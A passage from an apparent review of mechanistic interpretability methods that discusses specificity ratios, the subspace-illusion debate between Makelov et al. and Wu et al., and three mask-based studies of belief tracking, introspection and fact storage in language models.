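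The RAVEL result may come partly from how the score works. A patch that does nothing scores about 50 when cause and isolation are averaged. If the teacher scores 74, as the best DAS method did on the country of a city, then doing nothing recovers 68% of the teacher's score (50/74), unless the researcher subtracts the baseline from both numbers. Random latents that are mostly inactive would benefit in the same way. On MCQA, most pairs require a different letter, so doing nothing scores much lower.

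In a 27-billion-parameter model, the teacher worked at one location, but no small set of latents could reproduce it. Model size predicted such failures poorly. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone* tried to predict the recovery share for Gemma and Qwen models from two properties of the SAE's directions: how closely the best few align with the teacher's subspace, and how many independent directions they effectively span. When the researchers predicted each case from the others, these two properties explained 89% of the variation. Model size alone gave an R² of −2.00, meaning its squared errors were three times as large as those from always guessing the average. Before training anything, a researcher could therefore measure the SAE's directions to find out whether a small set is likely to exist.

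### The ratio of intended to unintended effects

A patch that passes these tests may still disturb other computations. RAVEL's isolation score covers only the other attributes of the same city, so the fourth test also applies the patch to unrelated text, such as news or computer code, and measures how much the model's predictions change. The patch passes if they change little. If they change a lot, the latents also take part in other computations, and a description such as "the country latents" is too narrow.

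A specificity ratio summarises these measurements:

specificity = size of the intended effect / size of the unintended effect.

For RAVEL, a simple version of the ratio is the cause score divided by 100 minus the isolation score. For a city's country, the best DAS method's ratio is 65.6/17.3, or 3.8. On verbs, the DAS patch that changed almost nothing gets 0.9 and the neuron mask that changed almost everything gets 0.8, so a ratio near 1 doesn't distinguish these two failures. A high ratio also doesn't mean that a patch is useful, because a patch that changes the country 1% of the time and other attributes 0.1% of the time has a ratio of 10.

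Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used such a ratio for Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, with genes in place of words. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on both models and labelled each latent with a biological process, based on the 20 genes on which it was most active. He then set 50 latents in one layer of each model to zero, one at a time, and compared the change in the model's output for genes that belong to the latent's labelled process with the change for all other genes.

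| Specificity of 50 latents | Geneformer | scGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 8.98 | 1.02 |
| Latents with a ratio above 2 | 30 | 0 |

Deleting a typical latent in Geneformer affected the genes in its process more than twice as strongly as other genes, while in scGPT it affected both groups about equally. This difference may not reflect the models. Kendiukhov's pipeline had not kept the real expression levels for scGPT, so he gave every gene a value of 1.0, which he says probably lowered scGPT's ratio of effects on process genes to effects on other genes.

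The Geneformer ratio depends heavily on how it is summarized. One latent had a ratio of 114.5, and a few such cases raise the mean far above the median. Dividing the average effect on target genes (−0.116) by the average effect on other genes (−0.005) gives a third figure, 23. Ratios are unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so researchers should report both effects as well as the ratio.

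Part of Geneformer's specificity probably comes from how Kendiukhov chose the target genes. Each latent is labelled using the genes on which it is most active, and deleting it directly changes activations only at genes where it is active. Activations at other genes can change only indirectly, through later attention layers. A specificity ratio above 1 is therefore likely even if the biological label is wrong. A stricter control would compare the labelled genes with other genes on which the latent is equally active.

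A separate experiment tested whether the latents represent which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed a gene. Suppression changed at least one latent for 92 of 100 genes. But the changed latents matched the known targets for only three of 48 genes that control other genes. So deleting a latent can have a fairly specific effect in the model even if the model has not learned the mechanism a biologist cares about.

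The ratio also depends on the type of intervention. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that represents 32 known features in eight dimensions. The model stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one axis. Suppose feature A points right, feature B points left, and the SAE has a latent that points right. The latent lies on B's axis but is active only when A is present. Deleting it from an input that contains B changes nothing, since it was already zero. Pushing the model's activation left along the same axis increases B and hardly anything else.

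In five such pairs, Bal measured specificity ratios of 143 to 310 when pushing the latent and effects of exactly zero when deleting it. Patching would also have no effect if A is absent from both the base and the source input, because the latent is zero on both. A specificity ratio measured by pushing a latent therefore doesn't guarantee that patching it will do anything.

### Pairs that should change and pairs that should not

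A test set mixes two kinds of base-source pairs. If the variable differs between base and source, patching it should change the output. If the variable has the same value in both, the output should stay the same even though the inputs differ in other ways. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) scores these separately in one of its experiments, calling the first score sensitivity and the second invariance. High sensitivity means that the patch carries the variable, and high invariance means that it doesn't carry other things that affect the output.

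The task was hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, W, X, Y and Z, each with 100 possible values, and the network has to classify whether the pairs W–X and Y–Z are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. The hypothesis has one variable for whether W equals X and another for whether Y equals Z. Flipping either variable alone always changes the correct output.

A single score could be misleading here. If a researcher drew all the objects at random, W and X would be equal only 1% of the time. The variable would then differ between base and source in about 2% of pairs, so a patch that does nothing would reach an IIA of 98%. The problem would show up in separate scores for invariance and sensitivity, because that patch would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

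PLOT, the method that Chang and colleagues tested, selects features without gradient descent. It patches each candidate on its own and records how the output probabilities change. It then makes the corresponding changes in the causal model and looks for the best overall match between variables and candidates. It does this with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. PLOT uses a second set of pairs to choose how many candidates to patch and how strongly. In this small network, the candidates were 48 neurons. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent.

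| | PLOT | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W equals X: sensitivity | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| W equals X: invariance | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Y equals Z: sensitivity | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Y equals Z: invariance | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Both methods pass. All four scores are high, so neither method gains from a test full of pairs that should not change.

In a second task, a small recurrent network added two four-bit binary numbers, and the variables were the carried bits. Chang and colleagues reported only the equally weighted average of sensitivity and invariance. DAS averaged 99.1%, so both scores must have been above 98%. PLOT averaged 76.7% when it selected from neurons in one step, which is consistent with anything from two equal scores to a perfect score on one measure and about 53% on the other.

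In one run shown in detail, this version of PLOT selected all 16 neurons of the network's state for each carry, so it patched the whole state and probably lost most of its points on pairs that should not change. Selecting from principal components in two steps required only one or two dimensions for each carry in that run, and averaged 93.6% over all runs.

The third task was MCQA in Gemma-2-2B, where the two variables are the position of the correct option and its letter. Chang and colleagues used input pairs that change the position, the letter or both. Patching the position should not change the answer when only the letter differs. If the three kinds of pair are equally common, a patch that does nothing scores 33% on the position. The one-step neuron version of PLOT averaged 43% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so at least one run must have scored below 28%, which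 is worse than doing nothing.

The paper also trains masks and reports how many features they select. The scores in the table are averages over five runs, but the feature counts come from one run.

| Method | Position | Features patched | Letter | Features patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask over neurons | 79 | 1,152 | 66 | 1,142 |
| Mask over principal components | 77 | 219 | 94 | 246 |
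| Mask over SAE latents | 71 | 109 | 80 | 166 |
| DAS | 92 | 32 | 87 | 512 |

The MIB comparison left open whether neurons beat SAE latents only because a mask can patch so many of them, and these sizes help answer that. Chang and colleagues limited PLOT to 1,152 dimensions, half of the vector, and the neuron masks appear to have reached the same limit. Under that limit, a neuron mask could not do well on the letter by copying the whole vector, and SAE latents beat it by 14 points with about a seventh as many features. On the position, neurons still led by 7 or 8 points, although scores varied between runs by 5 to 6. A size limit can therefore reverse which of two bases scores higher, at least for a variable that patching the whole vector transfers easily. A mask over principal components did about as well as neurons on the position and much better than both neurons and SAE latents on the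 letter.

### Features that don't interact can still have side effects

The geometry of a feature set does not establish that the set is causally specific, although people sometimes infer specificity from it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues found that changing the features for one concept can affect another concept even when the two concepts' features lie in separate subspaces and do not influence each other.

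They generated sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (three values) and subject area (four values). They could control how often two values occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By the usual correlational measures, the latents looked well separated, and most were informative about only one concept. However, each concept was spread over several latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

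The researchers then took the latent most correlated with each value, set it to five times its normal maximum, and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the evidence for every value changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. Independence divides the same change by the changes that other concepts' latents cause in the intended value. The table shows average scores for the SAEs trained on nearly uncorrelated concepts.

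| SAE type | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Trained on differences between inputs | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The denominator of these scores is the sum of a latent's effects on the values of other concepts. The four concepts have 11 values in total, so this sum has seven to nine terms. A latent that changed all of those values as much as its own would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14. A score of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to 3.4 times the intended one, but the average unintended change is a little under half the size of the intended one. The latents therefore favour their own concept, but with considerable side effects.

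Interactions between latents did not explain the side effects. Mueller and colleagues set two latents at once and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every type of SAE.

Two latents can affect a model without interacting, even if one of them changes more than one concept. Suppose the first latent raises the evidence for past tense by 3 and for positive sentiment by 1, while the second raises only positive sentiment, by 2. Setting both raises past tense and positive sentiment by 3 each, which is the sum of the separate effects, so the latents don't interact. The first latent still changes sentiment because later layers respond to its direction in more than one way. Measuring angles or interactions between latents can't reveal this.

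The experiment set single latents to unusually high values and measured the effects with a probe, not from the words the model would write. If the effects grow in proportion to the intervention, smaller changes would have the same selectivity, but Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity at only one strength in their main experiment. A mask trained for both cause and isolation might do better than the most correlated latent, because it can include a second latent whose side effect cancels that of the first. The side effects would cancel only if both latents change in the right proportion, which is another reason to test on new pairs.

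### The subspace illusion

The most disputed problem is that a patch can work for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can change the output exactly as predicted, even though the model does not normally use that direction to produce its answer.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and w. Coordinate u tracks the country (−1 for France and +1 for Japan), but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read w, and the model would answer "Japan" if w rose above 0.5, but w is always 0. The model gets the country through some other route. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0).

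We now patch along the diagonal d = (1, 1)/√2. The base activation's component along d is −1/√2 and the source's is 1/√2, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The activation becomes (0, 1). Coordinate w is now 1, and the model outputs "Japan".

| What the patch copies | New activation (u, w) | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | France |
| u | (1, 0) | France |
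| w | (−1, 0) | France |
| u and w | (1, 0) | France |
| The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Japan |
| The other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | France |

Patching along the diagonal changes the answer because the diagonal combines u, which carries information about the country, with w, which can influence the answer. Makelov and colleagues describe this as activating a dormant parallel pathway. A mask over a dictionary that contains the diagonal can produce this effect, but a mask over only u and w can't, since none of its four possible sets changes the answer. A researcher who sees only the successful patch would conclude that the diagonal stores the country.

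DAS is especially prone to this problem because it can select any direction. For a direction at angle θ to the u-axis, the patch changes w by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, so training DAS to produce "Japan" would select the diagonal. An SAE is less likely to learn that direction because its training rewards accurate reconstruction, and u and w never rise together in this example.

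But a mask can build up the same effect from many latents. Suppose that 50 latents respond to the country, and each one's direction happens to have a component of 0.02 along w. If the patch moves each latent by 1, w rises by 50 × 0.02 = 1. Mask training would favour latents whose accidental components have the right sign, because opening their gates lowers the loss. This risk grows with the number of latents available and the number the mask may select.

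Makelov and colleagues found real examples of the illusion in indirect object identification and factual recall. In the first task, patching one direction in a feed-forward layer substantially affected the predicted names, but patching the entire layer did not. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that dormant pathways should be common in practice. It also links the illusion to rank-one fact editing, which changes a fact through one simple adjustment to a weight matrix. Earlier work had found that such edits can succeed in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. A dormant pathway would explain this, because an edit can change the answer through the pathway even if the model normally retrieves the fact elsewhere.

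It is therefore a warning sign, and needs an explanation, when patching a selected set has a much larger effect than patching the full vector. In the example, patching the diagonal changes the answer but patching the full vector does not, and patching the other diagonal pushes w in the opposite direction.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that these situations occur but reject the label "illusion". They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on it would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. The same situations arise with ordinary interchange interventions, not only with learned directions.

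Patching part of an activation can change the answer even when patching all of it does not. Suppose the activation consists of two neurons, and later layers use only their sum. The neurons are −1 and +1 on the base input, and +1 and −1 on the source input. The sum is 0 on both inputs, so patching both neurons does not change the answer. Patching only the first neuron makes both neurons +1, which raises the sum to 2 and changes the answer.

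This is the same example in different coordinates, with u as half the difference between the neurons, which tracks the country but has no effect, and w as half their sum, which has an effect but stays at 0. Yet "the first neuron pushes towards Japan and the second cancels it" is a reasonable description of the network. Opposition like this also occurs in real models such as GPT-2, where some of the edges that matter for indirect object identification work against the right answer. A mask over neurons therefore doesn't protect against the illusion, because whether a patch looks like an illusion depends on which coordinates we treat as the model's own.

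Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions in the experiments are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. There is still room for agreement on practice. The 2023 paper claimed only that a successful patch needs further evidence, not that patching subspaces is unsuitable for interpretability, and Wu and colleagues credit its examples with advancing the field. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR.

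Running the model on a wider range of inputs gives further evidence. If w stays at 0 on every ordinary text a researcher can find, the patch has probably opened a route that the model never uses. If, without any patch, the two neurons sometimes fail to cancel and the answer then shifts towards Japan, the route is part of how the model works.

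## Three recent studies that selected components with a mask

Researchers who train a mask still make most of the decisions by hand. They propose what the model computes, write pairs of inputs that would reveal it, decide which parts of the model the mask can select from, and interpret the selection. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 work this way. They cover characters' beliefs, changes to a model's own activations, and stored facts, and their conclusions depend on the mask to different degrees.

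### How a model tracks characters' beliefs

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what the characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains.

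They hypothesize that the model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. At the token for each drink, it also stores the labels of the character and object that go with it. To answer the question, the model finds the drink stored with the labels of Carla and the cup, and passes that drink's own label, "second", to the last token of the prompt. A few layers later, it uses this label to look up the word "coffee".

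The researchers wrote pairs of stories that distinguish the label from the word. In the source story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the last token's vector from the run on this story into the run on the base story. If the vector holds the word, the model should answer "tea". If it holds only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. Patching consistently gave "beer" at layers 34 to 52. After layer 56, it gave "tea" in all 80 pairs. With no failures in 80 independent pairs, the true success rate on stories like these is probably above 96%.

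Patching the whole vector is enough to get these results. Prakash and colleagues then trained masks to find which part of the vector matters. For each layer and token position, they computed the singular vectors of activations from 500 prompts, which are much like principal components. They trained each mask on 80 pairs and validated it on another 80. The loss rewarded a high score for the answer the hypothesis predicts and penalised the sum of the gates. Patching only the selected directions also produced "beer" and "tea" at the expected layers.

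That agreement is informative only if the selection is small. Five hundred activation vectors have at most 500 singular vectors, which together reproduce all 500 activations exactly. A mask that selected all of them would copy almost everything that differs between two such stories, while covering only 6% of the vector's 8,192 dimensions. The researchers describe the subspaces as low-rank but don't state in the text how many singular vectors the masks selected. They also don't describe comparing the subspaces with random ones of the same size, or testing whether the patch disturbs anything else.

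Training was also very short. One pass through 80 pairs in batches of four gives 20 updates, and at the study's learning rate, each update moves a gate by about 0.01. A gate can move by only about 0.2 in total, so it can cross the rounding threshold of 0.5 only if it starts between about 0.3 and 0.7. If all the gates started at 0.5, they would stay partly open throughout, and the result would probably be close to a ranking by average gradient. Such short training can do little to exploit interactions between directions.

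The hypothesis itself has better support, partly because it also predicts when a patch should fail. The order labels first appear at the character and object tokens, and the model later copies them to the drink tokens and to the end of the prompt. Patching the labels where they first appear changes both copies, so the copies still match and the answer should stay the same. Holding the drink tokens at their original values means only one copy changes, so the model should name the other drink. It did so at layers 20 to 34, but rarely when the drink tokens could change too.

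Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing dataset of more varied stories. They found the labels and words at similar layers, but in significantly different subspaces. The model may store the same kind of label differently for different prompts, but two masks trained on the same stories might select different directions too. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the selection varies between runs.

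The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but patched only whole vectors because subspace experiments would have taken too much compute. The evidence therefore supports the claim that all three models pass on a label before looking up the word, at least in simple stories. Testing the claim that a small subspace carries only this label still requires the missing controls.

### How a model reports a change to its own activations

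*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model can detect that someone has altered its activations. The prompt lists ten words, each with a label such as a digit. The researchers either change nothing or add a concept vector to the residual stream at one of the words. The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text is the same in both cases, so the model can't get the answer from the text alone.

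The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials. In one control, they added random directions of the same length to the activations, and the models named the right position in at most 6.7% of runs. In the other, they put the concept's name into the text instead of altering the activations, and the models were right in at most 10.7% of runs, close to guessing among the ten positions. The models therefore don't respond merely to the size of the change or to an odd word in the list.

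In the middle layers, activations at the last token already differ depending on whether the model will name a position or answer "none". Clear information about which position was altered appears later, within a single layer. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for "gate heads", which control whether the model reports a change, and "router heads", which control the position it names. To find the router heads, they patched each attention head separately and kept the one or two per model that affected accuracy most.

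To select the gate heads, the researchers trained straight-through masks that chose exactly 32 of the 128 to 224 heads in the layers where the difference develops. They trained one mask to make the model name a position in an unaltered run by copying in head outputs from an altered run. They trained a separate mask to do the reverse, making the model answer "none" in an altered run. While training the mask that turns reports on, they fixed the router heads' attention on the token just after the altered word, where these heads seem to pick up the position, so that selecting heads that find the position would not help.

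The table gives percentages for concepts and words that the researchers did not use in training, averaged over six sets of labels.

| Model | Altered run: answers "none" | With 32 heads patched | Unaltered run: answers "none" | Unaltered run: names a position | With 32 heads patched | Altered run: names a position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 62.3 |
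| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 60.7 | 62.8 | 37.2 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 80.7 | 87.8 | 12.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 |

Patching 32 heads to suppress reports closed 85 to 94% of the gap between altered and unaltered runs, and patching them to produce reports closed 60 to 86%. Llama has the least room for improvement because it names a position in 37% of unaltered runs.

The 32 heads are 2.8 to 4.2% of all the heads in these models, but a seventh of the candidate heads in Qwen and a quarter of those in the other two. Random heads from the same layers are therefore a much better control than random heads from the whole model. Zou and colleagues drew ten random sets for each size they tried, and the learned sets of 32 had larger effects than the random ones on validation data.

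This comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers chose 32 because it was the smallest size at which the learned sets clearly beat the random ones in both directions and in all three models, so the validation results probably overstate the learned sets' advantage slightly. With only ten random sets, a rank-based p-value can't fall below 0.09. The random sets match the learned ones in depth, but not in how much the patch changes the activations.

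Two other checks make a lucky selection less likely. The researchers trained the two masks independently, yet the masks shared 16 to 18 of their 32 heads. Two random selections would share about five in Qwen and eight in the other models. In Gemma, the researchers repeated the search with nine earlier layers added. Random selection would have placed about 18 of the 32 heads in those layers, but one mask selected only five there and the other only two. The concentration in later layers was therefore not just a result of which layers the researchers had first searched.

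The best evidence that the heads do more than favour particular answers comes from reusing them with different labels. Zou and colleagues selected the heads using only the digits 0 to 9 in order, then patched the same heads when the labels were letters, number words, or shuffled digits, letters or number words. The patches moved the answers in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and label set.

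They also patched both groups at once, taking the gate heads' outputs from a run altered at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run altered at another. The models' answers matched the position altered for the router heads in 38 to 40% of cases and the position altered for the gate heads in only 3 to 5%. This supports the proposed division of roles, though the evidence is less clear for Llama, whose answers matched one of the other eight positions in about a third of cases.

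The study did not test these heads on unrelated tasks. The same heads might also make the model answer "none" when asked which of ten words is an animal. They would then control whether the model chooses any of the listed options, and the connection to introspection would be much weaker. The current controls support the narrower claim that these heads have more influence than other heads at similar depth on whether the model names a position in this task.

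### Whether a model stores a fact only once

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model uses the same components to recall a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in every prompt format. The formats include open questions, sentences with a blank, multiple-choice questions and statements to judge as true or false. They argue that if the model stores the fact only once, it should be impossible to remove it from one format and leave it intact in the others. They used masks to look for sets of components that would allow such selective removal.

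The candidates were all the attention heads and feed-forward neurons in OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers used a four-part loss to train a separate mask for each combination of fact and format. They trained on five wordings of the prompt and kept two more for testing.

- Setting the selected components to zero should reduce the probability of the right answer to chance.
- If a placeholder such as "xx" replaces "France" in the prompt, restoring the components' normal values should bring back the right answer.
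- Neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.
- The set should be small.

For multiple-choice questions, Elhelo and colleagues added a term that pushes the combined probability of the three wrong options towards 75%, leaving 25% for the right one. Without this term, a mask could lower the probability of "Paris" by stopping the model from choosing any option at all. The ideal result is a model that can still answer multiple-choice questions but has to guess on this one.

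The restoration test needs a similar safeguard, because a mask for France might select components that help to answer any question about capitals. Restoring their normal values would then bring back "Paris" for a prompt about France, but also "Berlin" for a prompt about Germany. The loss penalises this, and the researchers check for it on facts they left out of training.

When OLMo-2-7B was tested on the official languages of countries, zeroing the selected components reduced accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts and formats changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. A smaller experiment on Gemma-2-27B gave similar results, except that components selected for filling in a blank also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions, so these two formats probably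 share some components.

The new wordings and facts make it unlikely that the masks merely fitted their training prompts. Elhelo and colleagues also consider whether the model has one shared store of facts and a separate mechanism for reading it in each format. If so, removing one of these mechanisms should damage every fact in that format, and removing part of the store should damage a fact in every format, but they observed neither effect.

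However, the loss penalises both kinds of damage, so the trained mask would leave out shared components even if the model relied on them. Suppose the model needs both a shared group of neurons and a format-specific group to recall a fact. Zeroing either group would remove the answer, but the mask would select only the format-specific one. The experiment shows that format-specific sets exist, but it does not rule out a shared store.

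The restoration test only partly answers this objection. It shows that the selected components can bring back the answer on their own, but their normal values may already contain an answer that other parts of the model retrieved. Davies and colleagues' mask had this problem when they trained it on a single requirement. It selected late components that probably write the finished answer.

In their main experiment, Elhelo and colleagues prevented masks for different formats from selecting the same components. When they removed this rule, the masks still overlapped very little. On average, the neurons shared by two formats made up 5% of the neurons selected for either, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. But two masks trained separately for the same fact and format might also overlap very little if the model has many interchangeable ways to produce the answer. The researchers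 acknowledge that they did not measure this redundancy.

A useful control would split the wordings of a single format into two groups and train a mask for each, with a penalty for affecting the other group. If the masks also selected separate components for "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the capital city of France", the separation would not be specific to formats.

The paper's text also doesn't give the number of selected components. The penalty divides the number of selected heads by the total number of heads, and does the same for neurons. Because models have far more neurons than heads, selecting one head adds as much to the penalty as selecting hundreds of neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, the masks trained without the rule against overlap selected no heads at all, which may reflect this difference in the penalty more than how the model stores facts.

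The researchers also ran a separate experiment without masks, following OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints. In 48% of cases where the model could already recall a fact in one format and was competent in another, it still failed to recall the fact in the second format. This is also evidence against a single store, but some formats are easier than others. A weak memory of "Paris" may be enough to pick it from four options but not to produce it unprompted. Consistent with this, recalling a fact in a multiple-choice question poorly predicted recalling it in an open one.

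Elhelo and colleagues also reused the masks while the model reasoned step by step. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, they removed the components for one other format, choosing the format whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell by 11 to 31%, compared with at most 8% when the model answered directly. They conclude that reasoning draws on components for several formats. Part of this difference probably comes from how the masks were trained, because the training penalised damage to direct answers in other formats but not to step-by-step answers.

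### How human choices limit the mask

A mask can select only from the candidates it is given, so it cannot correct a poor choice of them. Zou and colleagues made only attention heads candidates, because reporting on one word requires moving information to another position. Feed-forward networks may also process that information at each position, but the study's masks could not have selected them. Elhelo and colleagues avoided this limit by making nearly every component a candidate, but this also gave the search far more ways to satisfy the loss with a set that does not reflect how the model is organised.

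People also build their hypotheses into the loss. For example, fixing the router heads' attention during training assumes that reporting a change and locating it are separate steps. This helps the mask find heads for one of the steps, so the selection alone is weak evidence that the steps are separate. Patching the two groups from different runs gives better evidence, because neither the mask nor the ranking was trained to produce that result.

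The more a conclusion depends on the mask, the more it needs controls on the search itself. Prakash and colleagues' main evidence for order labels comes from patching whole vectors, which doesn't depend on masks. The knowledge-base study relies on its masks for the claim that different formats use different components, so the missing comparison between repeated searches matters much more there.

None of the three studies compares its mask with a hand-chosen or ranked set of the same size. Zou and colleagues could have done so with little extra work. They had already patched every head separately to find the router heads, so they could have recorded each head's effect on the rate of "none" answers in the same runs and tested the top 32. The studies show that masks can find components with the intended effects, but not whether a simpler method would have found them too.
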